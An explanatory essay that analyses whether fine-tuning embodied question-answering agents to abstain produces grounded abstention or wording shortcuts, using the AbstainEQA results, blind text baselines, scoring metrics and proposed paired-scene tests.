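# Does supervised fine-tuning teach embodied agents to recognise unanswerable questions, or only to refuse?

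## What does it mean for a robot to know that it cannot answer?

Robots and simulated agents that answer questions about their surroundings often respond even when nothing they have seen supports an answer. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an elderly user who asks a household robot whether the bathroom floor is wet. The robot has never entered the bathroom but replies that the floor is dry, so the user may go in and slip.

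The obvious remedy is to train the robot on examples of saying that it does not know. The robot may then learn to notice gaps in its evidence, such as having no views of the bathroom, or it may learn only which questions tend to get a refusal. To tell these apart, we need some vocabulary and a scoring method that does not favour a robot that refuses everything.

### Agents that answer questions about a scene

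An embodied agent is a real or simulated robot that perceives a physical or 3D scene and answers questions or acts in it. Answering questions this way is called embodied question answering (EQA), and *OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, 2024) describes two forms of it. In the episodic-memory form, the agent answers from a fixed recording of first-person views, such as smart glasses would collect. For example, the wearer asks where the keys are, and the recording shows them on the kitchen island. The bathroom case is also of this form. In the active form, the agent moves through the building to gather views before it answers, as a robot might search a home for cayenne pepper. Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about a pillow without specifying which one, and a robot that wanders aimlessly around the house.

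Majumdar and colleagues had two more annotators check every question and removed those that were unanswerable or ambiguous. That made sense for a test of perception, but it left 1,636 questions on which abstaining is never right. Wu and colleagues' benchmark, AbstainEQA, keeps these questions and adds 1,636 that call for abstention.

Many current agents of this kind run on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. *VISOR* (2026), a paper on testing robots, describes the usual design, in which a vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, a small connecting module translates these into a form that a language model can read, and the language model writes the reply. A vision-language-action model (VLA) extends this design to movement. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) names RT-2 and OpenVLA as examples. At each moment $t$, a VLA computes an action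 $a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t, l)$, where $o_t$ is the current observation, $l$ is the instruction and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) describes the action as a list of numbers, such as joint velocities or gripper commands. A model that outputs only these actions cannot decline in words and can only move or stay still.

### Questions without an answer

Wu and colleagues sort unanswerable questions by what stands in the way of an answer.

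| Type | What stands in the way | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actionability limitation | Answering takes a physical action that the agent cannot perform | What is inside the box in the living room? |
| Referential underspecification | Several things fit the description | What is on the white cabinet? (There are several.) |
| Preference dependence | The answer is a matter of taste | Is the painting on the wall beautiful? |
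| Information unavailability | The observations lack the fact in question | Who put the vase on the table? |
| False presupposition | The question assumes something untrue of the scene | What material is the teddy bear on the bed? (There is no bear.) |

Some of these questions depend on the scene much more than others. The cabinet question has an answer if one white cabinet is in view, but not if there are three. The question about the painting's beauty has no factual answer in any house, so an agent with its camera covered could correctly abstain on it every time. A good score on questions of taste is therefore weak evidence that the agent is using what it sees.

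To measure how often people ask unanswerable questions, Wu and colleagues had 50 non-experts write 500 questions about 152 first-person videos of indoor scenes, with five videos per participant. Two annotators then tried to answer each question from the video. If both concluded that the video gave no answer, the question counted as a case for abstention. If their answers conflicted, a senior annotator decided, and questions that remained unresolved also counted as cases for abstention. These cases made up 162 of the 500 questions, or 32.4%. The rule for unresolved questions probably raises the figure slightly. On the other hand, the participants had watched the videos, so they had a fair idea of what the robot could have seen, unlike a user asking about a bathroom from another room.

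Questions also don't divide neatly into answerable and unanswerable. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026), a study of video models rather than robots, adds "guessable" questions, for which the footage holds clues but no proof. After one model was trained to refuse whenever the evidence fell short, it stopped guessing altogether and refused 84.6% of the guessable questions. Whether that is a fault depends on the use, since a hedged guess about where the keys are is helpful, but one about whether a floor is wet may not be.

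Abstention in this sense differs from refusing a harmful request, which is what "refusal" usually means in discussions of chatbots. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026), which tests VLMs as planners for robots, distinguishes the two. It uses benign instructions that cannot sensibly be carried out, such as putting the keyboard inside the cup or handing over the red block without touching it. A robot could refuse every malicious command and still attempt instructions like these.

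Asking for clarification is more closely related to abstention. Wu and colleagues treat abstention as the decision that comes first, since an agent must recognise that it lacks grounds for an answer before it can work out what to ask. They accordingly score "Which picture?" as abstention, because it commits to no answer, and "Most likely red" as an answer, however unsure it sounds.

### What fine-tuning trains

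Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a working model to reproduce given responses to given inputs. For example, in a scene from the supplement to *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, three paintings hang on a wall, and the user asks what the painting on the wall depicts. The input is the video frames and the question, and the target response is "Sorry, which painting do you refer to?"

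The model reads the frames and the question and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training compares that prediction with the target's actual first token, then moves on to the second with the first supplied, and so on to the end. Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning*, write the resulting cross-entropy loss in a form equivalent to

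$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid v, q, a_{<i})$$

where $v$ stands for the images, $q$ for the question, $a_i$ for the $i$-th token of the target and $a_{<i}$ for the tokens before it. If the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.05, that token adds about 3.0 to the loss; at a probability of 0.9 it adds about 0.1. An optimiser adjusts the parameters to bring the sum down, and the process repeats over the whole training set.

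The sum includes only the response tokens, as in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced the LLaVA model, so no term in it measures whether the model counted the paintings. The model also receives the earlier target tokens while it predicts the later ones. The rest of a refusal is easy to predict after "Sorry", so the model mostly chooses between answering and abstaining in the first word or two.

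The model can lower the loss by using anything in the input that helps predict that first word, such as the number of paintings, or the word "who" if most "who" questions in the training set end in a refusal. If most of the targets are refusals, refusing more often also lowers the loss.

A small calculation shows how strong the pull of wording can be. Suppose that half of the training questions call for abstention, and that a model which reads only the question can give the correct choice a probability of 95% and is right 95% of the time. A model that knows nothing and assigns even odds has an average loss of 0.69 on the choice. Reading the question alone brings this down to about 0.20. All that the images can still contribute is the last 0.20. In general, if $Y$ is the choice between answering and abstaining, the most that looking at the scene can take off the average loss is

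$$H(Y \mid q) - H(Y \mid q, v)$$

where $H$, the conditional entropy, measures the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once the inputs after the bar are known. When the wording settles the matter throughout the training set, this difference is zero. Zhou and colleagues estimate a similar quantity on single examples: they take the log-probability of the target response with the image in place and subtract its log-probability with random noise instead of the image. They conclude that learning to generate responses cannot by itself prevent a model from ignoring the picture.

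Such rules do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) calls them shortcuts. Robot training has produced the opposite shortcut, in which the model neglects the language input. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a VLA trained without instructions completed 44.6% of its trials across 24 simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same design trained with instructions. The training and test scenes were so alike that the image alone was nearly always enough to identify the task.

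A shortcut is not inevitable. A VLM that already attends to the scene may keep doing so during fine-tuning, since using the scene also lowers the loss. But the loss does not measure whether the model refuses for a good reason or because of a shortcut.

### Grounded abstention and surface refusal patterns

Abstention is grounded when it depends on how the question relates to the evidence, so that it changes when the relevant evidence changes. It is a surface refusal pattern when it follows the question's wording, or a general tendency to refuse, regardless of what the scene shows. An agent that correctly abstains on the question about the three paintings could be doing either, and might give the same reply word for word in both cases. The difference appears when the scene or the wording changes.

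| Change | Grounded abstention | Refusal driven by wording | General readiness to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, but only one painting on the wall | Answers | Still abstains | Still abstains |
| Same scene, question reworded with the same meaning | Still abstains | May answer, if the telling words have gone | Still abstains |
| A type of unanswerable question absent from training | Abstains, if the ability extends to the new kind of gap | Answers, unless the new questions share telling words with the old | Abstains, and does so on answerable questions too |

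Changing the scene while keeping the question fixed is the clearest test, because the wording cannot explain a difference in the reply. The supplement has a second pair of this kind, in which the user asks for the brand of a monitor that shows no brand in one scene and the letters "HP" in the other. Rewording the question is a less decisive test when it changes the meaning. "What is the object on the wall?" has no single answer in a room with several objects, while "What is the white object on the wall above the TV?" does, but an agent could get both right from the extra detail in the second question without looking at the wall.

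Failure on a new type of question shows that an agent's ability is narrow, but does not by itself show that the agent was ignoring the scene. An agent might really count paintings and still not recognise that it cannot see into a closed box. Real agents may also match different columns for different questions. For example, an agent might check the scene for a missing teddy bear but rely on wording when a question begins with "who".

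Wu and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning improves "abstention awareness", and found that their fine-tuned model scored about as well with the images removed. Awareness is best taken here to mean grounded abstention that holds up across scenes, wordings and types of question, and "knowing" that a question has no answer means the same. This definition covers only how the agent behaves when these change, not whether it is conscious or experiences doubt.

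### Scoring abstention

On a test with 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, an agent might abstain on 60 of the unanswerable ones and 10 of the answerable ones.

- Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains: 60 of 100, or 60%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains: 10 of 100, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions: 60 of 70, or 85.7%.
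- Accuracy is the share of all questions on which it makes the right choice between answering and abstaining: 60 plus 90 out of 200, or 75%.
- F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which here gives 70.6%.

Accuracy in this sense measures whether the agent was right to answer or to decline. An agent that gives a wrong answer to an answerable question still counts as accurate, because it was right to answer. Wu and colleagues score the content of answers separately, as correctness.

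Now compare that agent with a more sparing one and with two that do not discriminate at all.

| Agent | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains on 60 unanswerable, 10 answerable | 60% | 10% | 85.7% | 75.0% | 70.6% |
| Abstains on 40 unanswerable, 5 answerable | 40% | 5% | 88.9% | 67.5% | 55.2% |
| Always abstains | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
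| Never abstains | 0% | 0% | undefined | 50.0% | 0% |

The agent that always abstains has perfect recall. Half of its abstentions are right, so its precision is 50% and its F1 is $2 \times 0.5 \times 1 / 1.5$, or 66.7%. That is more than eleven points higher than the sparing agent's F1, although only the sparing agent has any ability to tell answerable from unanswerable questions, and accuracy correctly ranks the sparing agent higher.

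An agent can raise its F1 by abstaining on almost every question. Wu and colleagues gave HM-EQA, an agent that explores before it answers, a detailed prompt listing the five types of unanswerable question. Its F1 rose from 36.76% to 66.42%, while its accuracy fell from 53.26% to 49.73%. With the prompt, its recall was 99.46% and its precision 49.86%. On the 184 pairs of questions in the active setting, these figures fit an agent that abstained on 183 of the unanswerable questions and on every answerable one.

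Precision and F1 also depend on the mix of questions. Researchers often balance the two classes, as *Stick to What You Know* (2026) does for text models by dropping questions at random until the classes are equal in size. In the survey of human questions, though, only 32.4% called for abstention. At that rate, the agent with 60% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 74%, compared with 85.7% when the classes are balanced. Recall and the false-alarm rate don't change with the mix, which is a good reason to report them together.

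## What happened when an embodied agent was fine-tuned to abstain?

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a VLM on AbstainEQA, and its abstention recall rose from 26.94% to 83.27%. When they fine-tuned the same model on the questions alone, without images, its recall was 86.12%. A simple statistical classifier that weighs only the words of a question reached 85.07%. They concluded that the fine-tuned model relies on wording rather than on the images, and called its gains "illusory".

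The experiment clearly shows that a model can do well on AbstainEQA without images. It is less clear that the model with images ignored them, because two models can get the same score in different ways. How strongly the result supports the conclusion depends on details such as who wrote the test questions and how many there were.

### Building the benchmark

The 1,636 answerable questions come from OpenEQA. For the 1,636 unanswerable ones, Wu and colleagues had annotators watch videos from HM3D and ScanNet, two collections of scanned indoor spaces, and write two questions of each of the five types per video. Each question has a reference response, such as "Sorry, I can not open the cabinet" for "What is in the cabinet beneath the TV?" The annotators also marked the frames that show why the question has no answer and briefly described the gap, and two other people checked the work. The whole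 process took 460 hours of human labour.

The paper's abstract describes the writing a little differently, as turning well-posed questions into ambiguous variants. The difference affects what a blind model can learn, because an unanswerable question made by cutting a few words from an answerable one shares most of its vocabulary, while one written from scratch may share none. For the 184 questions in the active setting, the annotators kept the original target object so that the robot's route would have the same start and end, but they had no such constraint for the rest.

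A language model then rewrote every question into five variants with the same meaning. Five variants of 3,272 questions make 16,360 in all.

The agents reply in free text, so something has to decide whether a reply counts as abstention. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as the judge. It receives the question, the agent's reply and the reference answer, and it outputs "Yes" or "No". With a second prompt, it rates how well the reply matches the reference on a scale from 1 to 5. If $\sigma_i$ is the rating of reply $i$ and there are $N$ replies, the correctness score is

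$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\sigma_i - 1}{4} \times 100\%$$

so a reply with a rating of 3 earns half marks.

To check the judge, GPT-4o, Wu and colleagues collected 300 responses, 60 each from four models and from human participants, and had four people score them. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on whether a reply was an abstention 92% of the time. Its precision was 95% and its recall was 85%, so it missed about one in seven of the replies that people counted as abstentions. Its ratings on the five-point scale had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the human ratings, about the same as the annotators' agreement with one another (0.89 to 0.92).

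The judge is accurate enough to detect a jump of 56 points. Even if GPT-4o missed 15% of the untuned model's abstentions, that model's true recall would be only about 32%. But the judge may not reliably detect small gaps. None of the 300 responses came from a fine-tuned model, whose refusals tend to open with a stock "Sorry" and are probably easier to recognise. The judge is also instructed to consider whether a refusal is justified given the reference answer, so it could overlook some refusals on answerable questions, which would make the false-alarm rate look lower than it is.

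### The comparison

Wu and colleagues experimented with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available VLM with about 7 billion parameters. They compared the untuned model, three fine-tuned versions and two text classifiers.

| System | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | F1 | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 26.94% | 77.65% | 59.59% | 40.00% | 40.66% |
| SFT with images | 83.27% | 89.08% | 86.53% | 86.08% | 63.92% |
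| SFT with "random" images | 83.27% | 87.93% | 85.92% | 85.53% | 65.45% |
| SFT on text only | 86.12% | 86.83% | 86.53% | 86.48% | 55.65% |
| BERT | 86.08% | 84.12% | 84.90% | 85.09% | – |
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 85.07% | 86.48% | 85.88% | 85.77% | – |

The two classifiers output only a label, so they have no correctness score.

Wu and colleagues do not give the size of the test, but the percentages in all four rows for the Qwen model match, to two decimal places, a test with 245 unanswerable and 245 answerable questions. Some multiple of those numbers would also fit. The counts below assume 245 of each.

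| System | Correct abstentions (of 245) | False alarms (of 245) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 66 | 19 | 7.8% |
| SFT with images | 204 | 25 | 10.2% |
| SFT with "random" images | 204 | 28 | 11.4% |
| SFT on text only | 211 | 32 | 13.1% |

Fine-tuning with images added 138 correct abstentions and only six abstentions on answerable questions. A general readiness to refuse would have raised both counts, so the model must have learned some cue that separates answerable from unanswerable questions on this test. That cue could be in the scene, the wording or both.

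The fine-tuned model also learned to abstain on types of question it had mostly answered before. On the full benchmark, the untuned model abstained on 83.38% of the questions about unavailable information, but on only 10% to 20% of each of the other four types. Because the five types occur in roughly equal numbers, average recall on those four must have risen to at least 79% for overall recall to reach 83.27%.

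The rise in correctness from 40.66% to 63.92% is harder to interpret. In a separate comparison of prompts, Wu and colleagues report a correctness of 63.33% for the untuned model, although its recall and accuracy are close to those in the fine-tuning table. They probably averaged correctness over different sets of questions in the two comparisons. If the fine-tuning table includes the unanswerable questions, for which the reference answer is a refusal, then much of the rise comes from counting the new abstentions a second time.

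### How words alone can predict the label

TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, turns a question into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. The number for word $t$ in question $d$ is

$$x_{t,d} = \mathrm{tf}(t,d) \times \ln\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}(t)}$$

where $\mathrm{tf}(t,d)$ is how often the word occurs in the question, $N$ is the number of questions in the training set and $\mathrm{df}(t)$ is how many of them contain the word. Rare words get large numbers and common ones small numbers. The list takes no account of word order.

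Logistic regression then gives each word a weight $w_t$, adds up the weighted numbers with a constant $b$, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{abstain} \mid d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + \sum_t w_t\, x_{t,d}$$

Training chooses the weights that make the training labels most probable.

Suppose there are 100 training questions, half of them unanswerable. All 100 contain "the", so its number is $\ln 1 = 0$ and it has no effect. Four contain "vase", two from each class, so its weight stays close to zero. Ten contain "who", so its number is $\ln 10$, or 2.30, and nine of those ten are unanswerable.

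Among the questions with "who", the odds of abstention are nine to one, so $z = \ln 9 = 2.20$. Among the other 90 questions, 41 are unanswerable and 49 are answerable, so $z = \ln(41/49) = -0.18$. With the other weights at zero, training therefore sets $b$ to −0.18 and the weight of "who" to $(2.20 + 0.18)/2.30$, or about 1.03.

The classifier computes a 90% probability of abstention for "Who put the vase on the table?", and abstaining is correct if the video shows only the vase. It computes the same probability for "Who is standing at the table?", even if the video clearly shows a woman standing there. The second question is an example in the judge's scoring prompt, where the correct answer is "woman".

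One such word affects only a tenth of the questions, but a classifier can combine weak cues. If the odds of abstention start even and a question contains three words that each double them, the odds become eight to one, a probability of 89%. A classifier can reach 86% accuracy this way even if no single word reveals the label.

BERT, a small language model that processes words in context and in order, had an accuracy of 84.90%, no better than the 85.88% for TF-IDF. Word order therefore seems to add little, and most of the signal probably comes from vocabulary. The classifiers' success also depends on having been trained on this benchmark. Wu and colleagues report that even GPT-5, given the images and a prompt to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, had an accuracy of only 79.25%.

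### Where the cues come from

Different people wrote the answerable and unanswerable questions in AbstainEQA. OpenEQA's annotators wrote questions for an agent to answer, and checkers removed the ambiguous ones. Wu and colleagues' annotators were later instructed to write five specified kinds of unanswerable question. Any difference in how the two groups phrased their questions would therefore also distinguish the two labels, even if it had nothing to do with whether a question has an answer. Rewriting each question five times varies the phrasing but keeps the meaning, so a question about who did something is still about who did it.

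Each type also has typical wording, and one of Wu and colleagues' prompts lists triggers such as "inside", "open" and "measure" for questions that require a physical action, "pretty" and "comfortable" for questions of taste, and "Who put this here?" for missing information about past events.

Relying on such words is sometimes justified. A model can rightly abstain on questions of taste without visual input, and a video of an empty living room will seldom show who put the vase on the table. A high blind score on questions like these does not indicate a fault.

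Questions about taste, physical actions and unavailable information can explain only part of the text-only model's 86.12% recall. They make up about 60% of the unanswerable questions, so even if the model had abstained on all of them, it would also have needed to abstain on about 65% of the rest. The rest contain ambiguous references or false presuppositions, so the decision to abstain should depend on what is in the room.

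Specific descriptions may explain part of this, since the questions that passed OpenEQA's checks tend to identify their object precisely, unlike one about "the object on the wall". Success on questions with false presuppositions is harder to explain. One benchmark question is "Is there room on the round dining table to eat?", but the table in the scene is rectangular. The wording doesn't reveal the table's actual shape, so a text-only model that gets such questions right has probably learned the annotators' style or was trained on a near-copy.

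Wu and colleagues also compared how often words appear in the two halves of the dataset and singled out "who" and "design" as cues that drive the decision to abstain. But word frequencies only show what a model could learn from the dataset. Finding out what the fine-tuned model did learn would require testing it, for example by replacing "who" with "which person" and checking whether its reply changes.

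Wu and colleagues' survey could be used to test how much of the signal comes from having different authors, because the same people wrote both kinds of question and were not told to make any unanswerable. If a text classifier trained on AbstainEQA did much worse on the survey questions, its benchmark score would depend heavily on the annotators' habits. If it did nearly as well, people's natural wording would help distinguish the two kinds of question. Wu and colleagues do not report such a test.

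### What equal scores can show

There is a good argument for Wu and colleagues' conclusion. The model with images had everything the text-only model had, plus the scene. The scene settles some questions that the wording leaves open, so if the model with images had used the wording equally well and also checked the scene, it should have scored higher. But by the counts above, both models made the right choice on 424 of 490 questions.

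However, the model with images may have used the scene on some questions and relied less on the wording on others. The totals would then be the same even though the two models were right on different questions. If both followed the same verbal rules, most of the 66 errors each model made should fall on the same questions, whereas only about nine would coincide if the errors were unrelated within each class. Wu and colleagues report only the totals. Comparing the replies question by question would be informative, though not decisive, because mislabelled or very hard questions would cause errors in both models whatever their methods.

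The text-only model also scores close to human accuracy, which Wu and colleagues give as 93.23% in a later comparison. The gap is 6.7 points, or about 33 of the 490 questions. A model that examined the scene as carefully as a person would outperform the text-only model by at most that much, and one that examined it only some of the time would gain less.

The text-only model is a separate model that was fine-tuned without images, so it had to rely on wording. Its score, like those of the two classifiers, measures how much can be inferred from the benchmark's wording, but not what another model does when images are available. Blind language models had already done well on earlier EQA benchmarks, and *Grounded, or a Good Guesser?* (Shelton, Wingerd and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset to separate blind models from grounded ones.

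The correctness scores suggest that the model with images used them. It scored 63.92%, compared with 55.65% for the text-only model, even though the text-only model abstained correctly slightly more often. The images most likely helped with the content of answers, such as the colour of a sofa. If correctness covers both halves of the test, the gap on the answerable half alone would be about 17 points. It is unclear whether the images also affected the choice between answering and abstaining.

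### The "random" images

The row with "random" images does not settle whether the decision to abstain depends on the scene. If Wu and colleagues had replaced each video with pictures of an unrelated room and recall had stayed at exactly 83.27%, the decision could hardly depend on the scene. But they write only that performance "barely changes when visual inputs are randomized". They do not explain, in the 2025 paper or in the conference supplement, what the random images were or whether they randomised the images during training, testing or both.

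The model's correctness score makes it unlikely that the random images were visual noise or pictures of an unrelated room. With these images, the model scored 65.45%, 1.5 points higher than with the regular images and 9.8 points higher than with text alone. Visual noise contains no information about the colour of the sofa, so it should lower the score to about the text-only level. Pictures of a different room would show a sofa of the wrong colour, so they should lower the score to that level or below. If correctness covers all 490 questions, the 9.8-point gap is at least three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

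A simpler reading is that the random images were frames picked at random from the same video. The model would then still see the right room, and its correctness and recall should stay about the same. The row would compare two ways of sampling a video, not test whether the model looks at the scene. The text-only model may also have answered poorly because a VLM works badly without any image input, in which case its score would underestimate how well a model should do with uninformative pictures. Until Wu and colleagues specify the procedure, the row is not good evidence that the model ignores what it sees. The text-only model and the two classifiers are still blind baselines.

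### How much the test could detect

On 490 questions, an accuracy of about 86% has a standard error of 1.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±3 points. The five trained systems range from 84.90% to 86.53%, and the scores with regular and random images differ by three questions, so ranking the systems means little. The similar scores also can't rule out a small benefit from using the images. A ten-point benefit would have shown up, but one of two or three points could easily have been missed. Since people score only about 7 points higher than the text-only model, a model could use the scene to close nearly half of that gap and still not be clearly distinguishable from the text-only model.

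The recall figures for TF-IDF and BERT can't come from a single run on 245 questions. Wu and colleagues may have tested the classifiers on a different sample or averaged several runs. Either would be another reason not to compare their recall with the VLM's to the nearest percentage point.

Wu and colleagues do not describe how they divided the data, which also matters because the dataset includes paraphrases of the same questions. If they had shuffled all 16,360 variants and set 15% aside for testing, the chance that at least one of the other four versions of a given test question was in the training set would be over 99.9%. A text classifier could then match the test question to its near-copy and reproduce the label, without learning any general rule about unanswerable questions. In that case, parity between blind and sighted models would partly reflect memorisation.

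This does not seem to have happened, at least not on a large scale. A classifier with near-copies of almost every test question would probably score higher than 86%. The test also has 245 questions per class. That is 15% of 1,636, rounded down, which fits with Wu and colleagues setting aside 15% of the original questions in each class. But 245 is also 49 times 5, so the test could consist of 49 questions per class in five variants each, or only 98 distinct questions in total. If a model then responded the same way to all five variants of a question, the margin of error would grow from about 3 points to almost 7, which is as large as the gap between the text-only model and people.

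Even if no question appeared in both the training and test sets, the same annotators would probably have written questions for both. The blind scores would then measure how well wording predicts the label when the same people write the training and test questions. A robot in someone's home would hear questions from people whose phrasing it was not trained on.

### The same question in two scenes

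Wu and colleagues also show their fine-tuned model's replies to the paired scenes with the paintings and the monitor. The model asked which painting the user meant even when there was only one, and replied that it did not know the monitor's brand even when the letters "HP" were visible.

These examples are more direct evidence about the fine-tuned model than the equal scores are, because this behaviour is expected if the model follows a rule based on wording, but not if its abstention is grounded. However, there are only two pairs, and Wu and colleagues picked them to illustrate the failure. They write that fine-tuned agents "often" behave this way but do not say how many pairs they tried or how many of those changed the model's reply.

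Poor perception could also produce the same replies. The letters "HP" may be too small for the model to read at the resolution of the frames, and the model could mistake a single painting shown from different angles for several paintings. One could test this by asking the fine-tuned model how many paintings there are, or by asking the untuned model for the brand. If the fine-tuned model counts one painting and still asks which one the user means, the fault lies in the decision to abstain.

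Later work has not filled these gaps. The abstract of the version at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference, still reports that fine-tuned models overfit to textual cues, and the project page repeats the claim with the same kind of example. *Semantic Flip* (2026) reuses the HM3D part of AbstainEQA to test a different training method and cites the TF-IDF result as a sign of shortcuts. It does not repeat the comparison between fine-tuning with and without images, so it is not a replication.

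Wu and colleagues propose, as future work, datasets that pair the same question with different scenes. Researchers could use them to measure how often a fine-tuned model changes its reply when only the scene changes, which they can't do with two chosen examples.

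## How can a test show whether the agent uses the scene?

The idea of asking the same question about different scenes comes from earlier work on question answering, where models given only the question often did about as well as models also given visual input.

### Question-only models and balanced pairs

Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, tested blind models, which receive only the question, on EQAv1, an early dataset of 8,985 questions about simulated houses, such as what colour the car is. One method found the same question, or the nearest match, in the training set and gave its most common answer. It scored 48.45%. The best navigating agent scored 53.58% when it started 10 steps from the object, but only 44.32% when it started 50 steps away. The lookup method worked well because all but 6 of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training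 set.

In *Look and Answer the Question*, Ilinykh, Emampoor and Dobnik (2022) gave EQA models incongruent, black or random images. Shelton and colleagues report that their model scored 38.0% on EQAv1 with vision and 36.2% without. In April 2024, Majumdar and colleagues still described the VLMs of the time as nearly "blind" on questions that require spatial understanding.

One remedy is to balance the answers across a dataset. *Multi-Target Embodied Question Answering* (2019) did this with yes/no questions, and its question-only models scored close to chance. But overall balance does not guarantee that question-only models will do poorly. Shelton and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every environment has dogs and none has cats. Half the questions ask about dogs and half about cats, so "yes" and "no" are equally common, yet a question-only model can get every question right. AbstainEQA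 has a similar weakness, since its two halves are equal in size but differ in wording.

Each question's answers need to be balanced across scenes, so that an agent can't do well from the question alone. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) rebuilt a dataset for visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers questions about single images. In the original dataset, a model could answer "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" and score 87% on them. For each question and image, they showed workers 24 similar images and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model given only the questions scored 48.21% on the original dataset and 41.40% on the balanced one.

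The pairs also allowed a stricter score, which counts a pair as correct only if the model answers both halves correctly. One model that saw the images and was trained on the original data scored 50.31% on the balanced questions but got only 13.5% of the pairs fully correct. It gave the same answer to both images in 59.9% of the pairs. Training on the balanced data raised the share of fully correct pairs to only 17.7%.

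### Two environments for each question

Shelton and colleagues applied per-question balancing to EQA. Their dataset, PQB-EQA, pairs each of 212 questions with two environments, giving 424 items. The environments come from the video game Minecraft, where the team built 312 bounded areas such as towns, caves and deserts. One question asks whether there are cobwebs on the houses to the southwest, and the answer is yes in one environment and no in the other. The questions come from conversations between paid players in cooperative games, and each is multiple choice, with its two answers as the options.

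Without images, GPT-4o answered 50.7% of the items correctly, which is 215 items compared with the 212 expected by chance. With screenshots recorded by people who had explored the environments, GPT-4o scored 82.7%. This difference of 32 points is larger than the 1.8 points on EQAv1 and the 6.3 on the active part of OpenEQA, although those figures come from different models.

The screenshots came from human players, who took an average of 278.8 actions per question, so the result shows that GPT-4o can use the right views, but not that it could find them. Shelton and colleagues also score individual items rather than pairs. With an item accuracy of 82.7%, the share of pairs with both items right could be as low as 65.4%, if every error is in a different pair, or as high as 82.7%, if the two items in a pair are always wrong together.

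PQB-EQA does not test abstention, since every question has an answer in both environments. The design carries over easily, though.

### From answers to abstentions

Each test pair consists of one question $q$ and two scenes, one in which it can be answered and one in which it cannot. An agent that sees only the question makes a decision $d = f(q)$, where $d$ is either "answer" or "abstain". Because $q$ is the same in both scenes, so is $d$, and the agent is right in exactly one of them. Over any number of pairs, it gets 50% of individual decisions right and both decisions right in 0% of pairs. This holds for every $f$, including one based on all the telltale words in the training set. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) likewise observes that guessing the most common answer to yes/no questions succeeds about half the time and never on a whole pair.

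For example, an agent could be asked "What brand is the monitor?" in two scenes. In one, the letters "HP" are visible on the monitor, and in the other, a plant hides them.

| Agent | Letters visible | Letters hidden | Items right | Pair right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | "HP" | "HP" | 1 of 2 | No |
| Abstains whenever it reads "brand" | Abstains | Abstains | 1 of 2 | No |
| Checks for a legible brand | "HP" | Abstains | 2 of 2 | Yes |

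The first agent may have read the letters correctly in the first scene, but it still fails the pair because it also names a brand when it cannot see one.

The same argument applies to abstention recall and the false-alarm rate. On a paired test, a deterministic blind agent abstains on the same questions in both sets of scenes, so the two rates are equal. For any agent,

$$\text{recall} - \text{false-alarm rate} = \text{share of pairs with both right} - \text{share of pairs with both wrong}$$

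On AbstainEQA, the fine-tuned model's recall was about 73 points higher than its false-alarm rate. A test could pair every question with both a scene where it can be answered and a scene where it can't. Wording alone could not produce a difference on that test, so if most of the difference remained, the model would have to be using the scene.

A language model that samples its replies may answer a question once and abstain the next time. If it abstains with probability $p$ regardless of the scene, it gets a pair right with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%. Researchers should therefore either make the model give its most probable reply or compare its pair score with 25%. With 100 pairs, a score of 35% would be more than two standard errors above 25%. Researchers should also show the agent each scene separately, because if it saw both at once, it could infer that the question was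 unanswerable in one of them and guess which.

### Choosing the pairs

A paired test rules out shortcuts in the wording, but the images can also contain shortcuts. Suppose a researcher hides the monitor's brand by erasing the letters with an image editor, which leaves a smudge. An agent that abstains whenever it notices a smudge will pass. *Semantic Flip* erases objects to create unanswerable cases, so it must guard against this too. A good control is a similar edit in the other scene, such as erasing a mug from the desk while leaving the letters visible. If the agent abstains in that scene, it is responding to the edit.

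Researchers can also change the answer without retouching photographs. For *Yin and Yang* (2015), people rearranged clipart scenes until the answer to a yes/no question changed. Goyal and colleagues instead had workers look for real photographs that changed the answer, but for 22% of the questions the workers found no suitable image among the 24 candidates. Some questions, such as one about the colour of a banana, have no natural counterpart.

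Questions of taste can't be paired for abstention, because no scene makes them answerable. The other four types in AbstainEQA usually can be, because whether they are answerable depends on the scene. A cabinet can be open or closed, a room can have one painting or three, a video can include or omit the person who put the vase on the table, and a teddy bear can be on the bed or not.

The teddy bear pair is the easiest to build and probably the least informative. If every unanswerable scene lacks the object in the question, the agent only has to detect whether the object is there. It could pass every such pair and still name a brand for a monitor whose letters are hidden. The monitor pair is harder because the monitor is in both scenes, and only the detail the question asks about changes. A test should therefore include several kinds of missing information and report a separate pair score for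 each.

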